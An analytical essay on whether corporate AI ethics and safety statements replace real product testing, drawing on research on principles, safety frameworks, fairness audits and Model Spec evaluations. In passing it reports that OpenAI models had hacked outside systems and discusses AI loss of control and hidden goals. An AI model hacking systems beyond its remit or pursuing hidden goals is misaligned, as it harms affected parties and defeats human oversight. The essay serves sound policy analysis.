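# Does Talk of AI Ethics and Safety Take the Place of Testing in Released Products?

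## The complaint and what would count as evidence for it

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Over the past decade, both have become part of how technology companies describe themselves. Developers publish statements of values, run "responsible AI" teams and release long documents on the risks of their own models. Critics say that these companies still keep releasing products with obvious faults that modest testing would have caught, and that the talk has replaced the testing.

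*Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) uses a sentence from Microsoft's responsible AI principles, "AI systems should treat all people fairly", to show how abstract such guidelines tend to be. Suppose a company with that principle sells a dictation program that gets 8% of words wrong for Londoners and 16% for Glaswegians. We can't tell whether the company has broken the principle, because it doesn't specify which groups to compare, which mistakes matter, how large a gap is too large or who should check. Microsoft may well test for gaps like this, but nobody could tell from the principle whether it does or which tests it runs.

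The complaint has changed over the years. In 2022 Luke Munn, a research fellow at the University of Queensland, objected that ethical principles were too vague to bind anyone, calling them "toothless principles which lack consequences and adhere to corporate agendas". Computer Weekly's *AI experts question tech industry's ethical commitments* quotes him alongside academics and an auditor who made similar remarks. A few months later, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) described companies that had answered early warnings with reassuring statements about ethics reviews and bias screening, and were now racing to release anyway. By July 2026 the complaint was that companies had made fairly specific promises and then loosened them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a review by the Future of Life Institute, a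 non-profit that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk. Its reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds.

### From principles to safety frameworks

AI principles began to appear in large numbers around 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for ethical guidelines up to April 2019 and found 84, of which 88% had come out after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. Most of the 84 mentioned transparency (73) and justice or fairness (68), but they differed on what those words meant and how to put them into effect, and several principles were not connected to the requirements for realising them.

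*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger set of 200 documents from 37 countries. Of these, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone. The review links this boom to a series of scandals. In 2016, for example, an analysis of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, found that it wrongly rated Black people as high-risk far more often than white people. Two more followed in 2018: an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising.

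Of the 200 documents, 96% set out norms, while 2% offered practical tools for carrying them out, and 98% relied on guidance without legal force. The sample covered public guidelines and would not have included a company's internal test suite, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how much testing companies did. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) still describes the guidelines as having almost no enforcement, and repeats the charge of ethics washing, which means using ethical language to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct.

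In October 2018, in the middle of the boom, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed something closer to a test. Developers would publish a standard document with each model, including results broken down by group, so that buyers could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta later formalised the idea of a system card, reasoning that risk depends on the data, the model and the finished product together. "System card" now usually means a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known problems.

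Safety frameworks, which came later, are companies' published rules linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company framework followed that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them afterwards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments", which require a company to apply a particular safeguard if an evaluation shows that a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

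That is much closer to testing than anything in the typical 2018 guideline, but the frameworks cover a narrow set of dangers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the main ones as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour by models. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compares, only Cohere's and NVIDIA's list discrimination as a risk. Most of the others would not cover a hiring tool that marks down women's applications or a chatbot that gives wrong tax advice, so a company could follow its framework fully and still release the sort of product that prompted the complaint.

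Counting the word "ethics" is also a poor way to measure how much a company talks about ethics and safety. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "ethics" appeared seven times, its highest count for any year. The counts aren't adjusted for the amount of text, so some of the growth in safety language may only reflect longer or more frequent posts.

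### Principle, commitment and testable practice

Companies often say something like "we take bias seriously". That sentence can become three quite different things.

A principle is a general statement of value that names no test. "Our products should work equally well for everyone" is a principle.

A commitment is a stated promise to do a particular thing, such as "We will publish the results of our bias tests before each release." An outsider can check whether the company published the results on time. But the company could keep this promise by running a very easy test, or by publishing very poor results and releasing the product anyway.

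A testable practice is an action with a measure, a pass mark and a named person responsible, so that an outsider could tell whether it was done. For the dictation program, the head of speech products might measure the share of words it gets wrong for speakers of twelve listed accents before each release, using at least 500 recordings of each, and publish the figures. The product would not ship if the error rate for any accent was more than 1.25 times the lowest. If the lowest rate was 8%, for Londoners, the most the company could accept for Glaswegians would be 10%, so a program at 16% would fail. People can dispute the choice of accents or the figure of 1.25 because both are stated, and they probably should.

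Real promises often fall between these forms. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the Seoul text, in which companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This commitment looks strong, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, so there is nothing to test a model against until each company writes its thresholds down. The promise to publish a framework was easier to check, and by November 2025 eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on such promises, and they averaged 52%.

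Some researchers are trying to turn whole lists of principles into tests. *Ethics Testing* (2026) argues for systematically testing generative AI against the 17 principles that Corrêa and colleagues extracted. It treats fairness as a principle that researchers already test widely, and aims to extend testing to the others.

### Four claims in one complaint

People who make the complaint tend not to distinguish between four claims: that talk of AI ethics and safety coexists with neglect of testing, that it makes individual developers less careful, that it draws money and staff away from testing, and that it holds off regulation that would require testing. Someone could believe any one of these and reject the rest.

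Coexistence is the easiest to establish. A case of it requires a company that has published a principle on some subject, a fault on that subject in one of its products, and good reason to think the company skipped an available test that would have found the fault, or ignored the result. A few such cases show that coexistence happens, and a fair sample of products would show how common it is. Evidence against it would be that companies that talk a lot also test thoroughly and fix what they find, so that most faults reaching the public are ones nobody could reasonably have anticipated.

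The other three are versions of the displacement claim, that discussion of ethics or safety causes developers to do less practical testing than they otherwise would. That comparison makes the claim much harder to show. Suppose that good practice calls for 100 tests before a release, and that a company which talks constantly about fairness ran 20. This shows only that the talk and the inadequate testing coexist. Whether the talk displaced any testing depends on how many tests the company would have run without it, which nobody observed. If it would have run 50, the talk displaced 30 tests, but if it would have run 10, the talk doubled the amount of testing, even though the product was still poorly tested.

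Comparing companies that talk a lot about AI ethics and safety with those that say little gives only limited evidence about whether talk replaces testing. If Corrêa and colleagues are right that scandals helped set off the boom in AI principles, the companies with the worst products may have had the most reason to publish principles. Talk would then be associated with product failures even if it did some good. Comparing a company with its own past has the same problem, because a scandal can increase both testing and talk.

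The first claim is that talk of ethics makes individual developers careless. An engineer who has just attended an ethics workshop might feel that the problem has been dealt with and check less. The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment that assigns developers at random. Half would read or write a statement of ethical principles, the other half would read something neutral, and everyone would then review the same product with the same planted faults. Fewer checks in the ethics group would support the claim. An equal number would count against it, provided the experiment was large enough to detect a difference, and a higher number would suggest that talk makes people more careful. Because assignment is random, the neutral group shows roughly what the ethics group would have done without the talk.

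Budgets and job lists could show whether talk of ethics and safety takes money and staff from testing. If a company's testing team shrank after it set up an ethics board, while similar companies without a new board kept their testers, that would support the claim. So would internal records of engineers moving from testing to writing policy. Evidence against the claim would be testing teams that grew along with policy teams, and by more than testing teams at similar companies. It also matters which budget pays for the talk. If a statement of principles comes out of the public relations budget, scrapping it would probably fund more public relations, not testing. Outsiders rarely see these accounts, so the claim is hard to confirm and about as hard to refute.

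The claim about regulation dates back to at least 2019, when Jobin and colleagues noted that critics thought companies might be using soft guidelines to avoid regulation altogether. A good model for testing it comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They asked people how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food, then described a voluntary industry scheme and asked again. The schemes involved either 30% or 70% recycled content, with either half the companies or all of them taking part. Relatively modest schemes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups.

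How many companies joined a voluntary scheme mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when there was no scheme, 16% when the whole industry joined a shallow one, and 4% when it joined a demanding one. If AI works the same way, a weak promise from every large developer would do more to prevent a law than a strong promise from a few. That is a big assumption, because the study measured opinions about hypothetical packaging schemes, not legislators' votes on AI.

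If empty promises do weaken the demand for regulation, exposing them may not bring much of it back. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, randomly assigned 2,112 Swiss voters to read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, a text about companies' voluntary environmental measures, or the text about voluntary measures followed by an accusation of greenwashing. The accusation lowered voters' faith in the measures but only modestly changed their support for new laws.

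The most readily available evidence about AI itself does not settle the matter. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of American voters, respondents preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Company promises have plainly not removed the demand for regulation, but without them support might have been 80%, or 50%, and we cannot tell which from a single poll. The law is similarly hard to interpret. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework much like those companies had been issuing voluntarily since 2023. Talk seems to have led to regulation here, unless California would otherwise have passed something stricter.

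## The case that ethics talk takes the place of practical work

The best-known argument that AI ethics displaces practical work is in Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022). He gives three reasons why ethical principles fail, then argues that the money and expertise behind them would do more good elsewhere. Only the last argument is about displacement, since principles could fail for all three reasons even if they cost nothing to write and kept nobody from testing.

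### Munn's argument

Munn first complains that the principles are too vague to apply. One principle in the Montreal Declaration, for example, is that AI should promote the "well-being of all sentient creatures". Computing helps people communicate and trade, but its carbon emissions harm other creatures, and the principle includes no method for weighing the benefit against the harm. Even oil and gas companies promote AI in the name of sustainability. A company can claim to follow such a principle by picking whichever meaning suits the product it has already designed.

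Munn also thinks that principles are isolated from the way technology companies work. Computing degrees often leave ethics to the last few sessions, if they cover it at all, and graduates then join an industry with a record of sexism and racism. A bad workplace culture is only indirect evidence about product testing, but Munn also cites more direct evidence from interviews at five companies developing AI. Every participant agreed that ethics mattered, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. He also cites an experiment in which telling developers to consider a professional code of ethics made no discernible difference.

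Companies face no penalty for breaking their AI principles. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave it no power to stop a project.

Munn then argues that in a "zero-sum world", any money and staff that go into ethics frameworks are taken from something better, which makes the frameworks dangerous as well as useless. He suggests two alternatives. One is a broader study of how AI adds to existing injustice, in which the people most affected have a say. The other is much narrower and involves measuring accuracy, auditing systems, documenting where data came from and making someone answerable for faults. If facial analysis software misclassifies people with darker skin because most of its training pictures show light-skinned faces, a developer can measure the error and reduce it with a more balanced dataset without first settling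 what fairness means.

That's a good example, but somebody still had to think skin colour was worth checking. Munn also recommends an auditing method that lets developers check, at each stage of a project, how well their work matches their organisation's principles, which requires the organisation to have principles in the first place.

Munn's paper called the turn to principles "not just fruitless but a dangerous distraction", but he was milder in an interview about a month after it came out. In *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (Hendrix, 2022), Mark Hansen, a journalism professor, asked him whether it was fruitless for a professional body to have a code of ethics. Munn said that it wasn't, and that a code was "good as a starting point" if people agreed on what its words meant.

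### Is the effort really zero-sum?

Munn gives no figures for what companies spend on principles, and no evidence of what they would otherwise do with the money. The zero-sum premise is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If engineers ignore ethics documents, as the interviews suggest, then the documents don't take up their time. Any diversion would have to be of company funds, the time of the few specialists who could do either kind of work, or the attention of the public and lawmakers.

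Ethics talk seems least likely to take the place of testing in company budgets. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, described some of the spending on ethics in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Facebook gave $7.5 million to an ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness with the US National Science Foundation. A $27 million fund at MIT and Harvard got most of its money from two technology investors. Ochigame, a severe critic of this spending, complains that five corporations shaped a whole academic field using "only a small fraction of their budgets". Companies of that size could easily have paid for both the ethics work and the testing.

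Some of the money even paid for the sort of work Munn wants. According to The Intercept, the MIT and Harvard fund helped create an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, which Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored. The study of skin colour in facial analysis and the proposal for model cards both came out at that conference, and Munn presents both as alternatives to ethical principles.

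Expertise is scarcer than money, and an expert who spends a week on a committee drafting principles can't spend that week measuring bias in a hiring tool. This is the most plausible way for Munn's premise to be true, but he doesn't show that it happened anywhere. His own broader programme on injustice would also take up these experts' time.

A popular version of the claim is that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, O'Hara (2026) accuses developers of preferring "doomster sci-fi to the hard yards of solving genuine problems".

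Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The doomsday headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, but didn't consistently make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, readers of the doomsday headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits the distraction claim. That result was borderline after correcting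 for the number of hypotheses tested, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

A person can easily worry about two things at once, but a safety team deciding whether to spend next month testing for bioweapons or for bias has a harder choice, which the experiments don't cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes several steps in the distraction argument, but accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well draw attention away from current harms.

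### Ethics washing and the postponement of law

Voluntary ethics can reduce testing, even if it costs companies almost nothing, if it holds off a law that would have required testing. This argument is stronger than Munn's because it doesn't need the zero-sum premise.

As early as 2019, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, warned in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* that technology companies were funding academic work on ethics to create an illusion of action and stall regulation. Tafani, in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, compares this funding with the tobacco industry's support for research that suited its business. In her view, AI ethics leads people to ask how to make automated decisions about individuals fair, when they should ask whether to ban them.

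The tobacco comparison suggests a deliberate plan, so it matters what the people involved said in private, some of which Ochigame quotes in an article in The Intercept. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI, a body founded by Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon, was drafting a statement for California officials about software that scores defendants awaiting trial. Ochigame and his colleagues thought courts shouldn't use the software at all, but the draft treated the software's faults as technical problems that better data could solve. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, complained in an email that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that didn't seem to work well. Ochigame also describes a meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing"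 effort. Both claimed their original intentions had been nobler. Neither man responded to requests for comment.

If Ochigame's account is right, people near the top of the effort knew that it was serving as cover. That doesn't show that they set it up for this purpose, and Ochigame describes the lobbying as successful "regardless of individual actors' intentions". The major companies in the Partnership also didn't sell pretrial software, so they had little at stake in that statement.

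Wanting to avoid legal trouble can also lead to useful work. Cynthia Dwork was the lead author on a 2012 paper that arguably founded research on algorithmic fairness. In an interview in the Intercept article, she said that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, but that Microsoft managers encouraged the research because they were developing a new advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems".

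Ochigame describes the companies as opposed to bans but happy with no law, or with a mild one requiring technical adjustments. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for weaker laws that would require adjustments such as tests for bias. If ethics talk helped Microsoft there, it made a testing requirement look like a reasonable substitute for a ban. People who want police to stop using facial recognition have good reason to call that ethics washing. But the requirement would have led to more testing of the products on sale, whereas the displacement claim predicts less.

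There is less evidence that voluntary ethics has delayed AI laws, though the packaging experiments by Malhotra and colleagues make it plausible. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average still preferred government to private authority over AI. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

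The closest current example is the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026, after a run of AI safety failures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to those failures. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

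The accord is a voluntary promise, made where the government might have passed a law. But Trump also vowed that day not to "stifle" AI, so without the accord there may well have been no law either. In that case the accord displaced nothing, and it will add some auditing if the companies keep to it.

### Products that don't work

Ethics talk might also displace testing by steering people towards the wrong tests. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI ethics usually skip the first question of whether a system does the job it is sold to do. They call the belief that it does the functionality assumption, and they find it among critics as well as salespeople. For example, someone who warns that a company's algorithm can control how people vote has accepted the company's marketing claims. Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles alarmed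 many people but turned out to be "barely better than chance".

Raji and colleagues note that few of the guidelines Jobin and colleagues surveyed acknowledge that AI might not work as advertised. Where the guidelines discuss trust, they tend to focus on getting the public to trust AI, with little on making the systems reliable enough to deserve it.

Raji and colleagues studied how AI systems fail, starting from a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies compiled with the help of journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was described as AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. They then sorted the failures into four groups.

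| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do the job, because the idea is unsound or the necessary data don't exist | Researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer criminality from faces |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out a safety feature | Idaho set disability assistance limits with a formula, after discarding two-thirds of its records because of errors |
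| Post-deployment failures | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its developers didn't plan for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | Sellers lie about or exaggerate what the system can do | ScaleFactor sold accounting software, but human accountants did most of the work by hand |

The database collects products that got into trouble, so it shows how AI products go wrong but not how often. These numbers therefore don't mean that 35% of AI products fail.

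Michigan's MIDAS program shows why the distinction between fairness and functionality matters. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. If MIDAS had accused every ethnic group at the same rate, it could have passed a fairness test and would still have accused thousands of innocent people.

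In Britain, the company behind an English exam used voice recognition to look for students who had sent someone else to take it. The company classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion on the voice evidence. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1% to 30%, which would mean about 340 to 10,000 false accusations among the roughly 34,000 "invalid" tests.

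Hiring tools come closest to showing an ethics test taking the place of a functional one. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of these tools focus on the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 30 men, it passes as long as it selects at least 24 women. A lottery that picked 30 of each would also pass, even though it doesn't assess the applicants at all. The audits rarely mention validation, which would involve checking whether the people a tool scores highly go on to do the job better. An employer could therefore buy a tool that passes its fairness audit but selects applicants no better than chance.

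The audits show that auditors neglected validation, but not why. The fairness audit may have taken the place of validation here by giving vendors a certificate to show buyers who would otherwise have asked for proof that the tool worked. Or perhaps nobody would have audited the tools at all without the four-fifths rule.

Treating a broken product as an ethical dilemma can also hide a simpler remedy, which is to enforce existing law. Raji and colleagues write, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can already act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

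### What has aged since 2022

Raji and colleagues described the fear of humans losing control of AI as "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well, and many of the systems on sale didn't work. This argument no longer holds for the most capable models. By September 2026, as Basu reports, OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, so they clearly work in the relevant sense. It doesn't follow that people will lose control of such models. In January 2026, O'Hara still listed existential risk among AI's "non-problems", on the grounds that nobody had shown AI agents would have the power or the inclination to pursue harmful goals. The intrusions are evidence that they have the power, but much weaker evidence that they have the inclination.

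Some of the 2022 paper's examples are also out of date. In one, a Google search feature answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do. Current models make that kind of mistake far less often.

Munn's premises that company promises are vague and carry no penalty no longer hold for all such promises. Safety frameworks now name specific dangers and tests, and California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. But most of these frameworks leave out fairness, and his description still fits many promises about it.

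The point about untested products still holds because whether a product works depends on the particular job. Predictive policing needs accurate records of when and where crimes happen, but police records reflect which victims come forward and where officers patrol. A more powerful model trained on those records would reproduce their distortions more precisely. Better models also don't stop salespeople from exaggerating or ensure that a benefits office checks a sample of fraud flags by hand before it accuses anyone.

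General-purpose models may make testing easier to skip. Ten years ago, a company that wanted to sell a hiring tool had to build one, and it probably measured the tool's accuracy, if only to get it working. Today the company can write a page of instructions for a general-purpose model and have plausible rankings of job applicants within hours. Even if the model is excellent at mathematics and programming, that isn't evidence that the applicants it ranks highest will be good at the job.

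## The case that principles and debate lead to practical work

People who defend AI principles mostly accept that stating a principle doesn't test a product. They argue that somebody has to decide what is worth testing, and that developers usually make that decision through principles and public argument.

*In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) is the most direct reply to Munn. Lundgren, a philosopher, agrees that many guidelines are poor and that guidelines without enforcement are ineffective. But most AI guidelines were only about five years old when he wrote, and he accuses Munn of picking the bad ones. He instead discusses a set from SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, which breaks seven broad principles into more than 70 requirements. One is that developers weigh a system's accuracy against how well people can explain its decisions. A hospital might put accuracy first,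 while a police force might give more weight to explanation because it has to justify its actions to the people it stops.

Lundgren also thinks that a principle such as fairness sometimes needs to be vague, because it has several reasonable measures that can conflict. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. The program flags 50 people in the first group and is right about 40 of them. It flags 20 in the second and is right about 16. The program is fair by one measure, since 80% of its flags are right in both groups. But among people who would not have reoffended, it wrongly flags 20% in the first group (10 out of 50) and 5% in the second (4 out of 80). When the groups' reoffending rates differ and the program makes mistakes, no adjustment can make its flags equally reliable in both groups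 and also equalise the rates at which it wrongly flags and wrongly clears people.

Lundgren proposes keeping the principle general and having the guideline require each developer to choose a measure and publish the choice. Outsiders could then check the product against that measure.

His examples of usable requirements are less convincing. He says that a requirement is good enough if a non-expert can tell whether a developer has met it, and his example is telling users about a system's abilities and limits in a "clear, understandable, and proactive manner". This has no measure or pass mark, so the dictation company could write "accuracy may vary by accent" on its website and claim to have met it. Another SHERPA requirement is a "low tolerance threshold for unethical behaviors", with no definition of the threshold or how to measure it.

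Lundgren cites the CE mark, with which manufacturers declare that their products meet European standards, as evidence that enforcement can rely partly on good actors, since companies often certify themselves. But the law requires the mark on many products, and regulators can take a product off the market if the declaration is false. He also suggests that companies make legally binding announcements that they follow a particular guideline, which would have a similar effect if courts enforced them.

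### Principles as a professional habit

Defenders of AI principles often compare AI with medicine. "Do no harm" is too vague to tell a doctor whether to assist a suicide, but it still affects how doctors see their job. Respect for patients' autonomy is a better example, because doctors used to assume they knew best. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it one of four principles of biomedical ethics, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A doctor who believes in the principle will explain an operation until the patient understands it, rather than just get a signature on the consent form. On this view, principles make rules work better because people put more effort into following a rule when they agree with the reason for it.

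That seems right, but medicine didn't rely on principles alone. Congress required review boards for much federally funded research on people in 1974, five years before the four principles were published. Medicine also has licensing bodies that can stop a doctor from practising, while companies can release a chatbot without a licence.

A published principle can also help whoever finds a fault. Suppose an engineer at the dictation company discovers the 16% error rate for Glaswegians two weeks before launch. Without a principle, she would be asking for a delay because she thinks the gap matters. If the company has told the public that its products work equally well for everyone, she can point out that the launch would make that statement false. She may still lose the argument, but a journalist can make the same point afterwards.

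Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, makes a broader defence, arguing that critics of ethics washing have slipped into "ethics bashing", treating ethics as nothing more than the boards and self-regulation schemes that companies call ethics. For Bietti, moral philosophy is a way to work out which policies are worth having, and it can count against self-regulation as easily as for it. For example, Ochigame's view that courts shouldn't use pretrial risk scores at all is an ethical position. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticising AI can let people avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Both arguments are good reasons to keep debating ethics, but neither shows that a company's principles lead to any testing.

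### Whether worries about AI compete

People who worry about human extinction tend to reject the distraction argument's assumption that worries about AI compete for a fixed amount of attention. A scandal about a hospital's infection rate, for example, makes reporters and regulators look harder at the whole hospital, so its surgical errors are more likely to come out too. Some of AI's problems also share remedies. Better methods for working out why a model gave a particular answer would help people look for both racial bias and hidden goals.

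One suggested explanation for the popularity of the distraction argument is that the two worries have different leaders, who don't much like each other. Taking extinction seriously raises the standing of the people known for warning about it, including on questions where the other camp thinks they are wrong. A simpler explanation is that people who think extinction is a fantasy will resent any time spent on it.

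Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who used to believe the distraction argument, has said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks the evidence goes against it both on what individuals worry about, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, and on what campaigners achieve. In his view, the two camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they are generally unwilling to work together. That order dealt with discrimination in areas such as housing and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

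One camp's unpopularity can also hurt the other. Some people worried about extinction have complained that hostility to AI ethics made the word "safety" unwelcome in Washington. They also concede that anyone with a limited budget has to choose between the two kinds of work, so the argument that the camps reinforce each other is stronger for public attention and lawmaking than for a small testing team.

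### From a warning to a safeguard

Work on dangerous capabilities is probably the clearest case of debate leading to tests. It began with a general worry that a capable enough model might help someone make a biological weapon. That worry was too general to measure, so companies had to define how much help would be too much. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

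The next step was to find out whether a model had reached the threshold. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic wasn't sure that the model had crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. These included tighter security against theft of the model and programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones.

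Other companies have similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, mentions the company's Preparedness Framework. In 2023 Britain set up a government institute to test models, and California law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Several companies loosened their thresholds in 2026, but the tests and the people who run them are still in place.

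Without the debate, companies would probably still have tested for hacking ability, because a model that finds security flaws is worth money. The biological tests are harder to explain commercially. Blocking questions about viruses annoys paying biologists, and in May 2025 there had been no chatbot-assisted biological attack to pressure companies to act. Fear of being blamed for the first one might have been enough to make them test, but much of that fear came from the debate.

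The debate led to tests because people described a specific danger in enough detail for somebody to measure it. General principles such as "AI should benefit humanity" contributed little.

The European Union offers a better example of general principles leading to practical work. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that 52 experts had worked on for more than nine months. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry representatives had got the group to delete the principles it had meant to treat as non-negotiable. Metzinger, a member of the group, had wanted it to rule out some uses of AI altogether, including state scoring of citizens. At that point the guidelines looked like a clear case of ethics washing.

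The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, refers to those guidelines, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* notes. The Act also bans social scoring, and its rules for high-risk systems call for testing against measures chosen in advance. Lawmakers might have written these provisions without the guidelines, but voluntary ethics didn't keep Europe from passing a law, if that was what the companies hoped.

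### When the principle trains the product

A car doesn't change when its manufacturer rewrites its mission statement. A language model can, because the developer can use the statement in training.

In a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the developer gives a model a difficult request together with the relevant written rules, and the model reasons about how they apply. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the answers. The developer then removes the rules from the requests and trains the first model on the best examples, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them. If the developer rewrites a rule and repeats the process, the model's behaviour should change too.

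OpenAI's main document of this kind is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, first published in 2024. Parts of it are much more specific than the principles Munn attacked. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should provide the plan without insisting that the user first justify the business ethically. People who disagree with that rule can still tell whether a model has followed it. OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly because a clear target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

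The Spec has also led to a test, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. It uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 points in the document. In one, a developer has set up a chatbot to reply with only a single haiku, and a user asks it for three romantic ones to choose from. Only a single haiku passes, because the developer's instruction outranks the user's. An OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

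This nearly turns a principle into a testable practice, but Guo and Wolfe set no score that a model must reach before release. The conversations are mostly simple and everyday, with no trick questions, images or long tasks that a model carries out by itself. The improvement since GPT-4o also doesn't show that training on the Spec worked. Newer models may simply be better at following instructions, and Guo and Wolfe point out that the Spec has changed since the older models were trained.

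In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also adds guidance on using context and drops most of the detailed rules about style.

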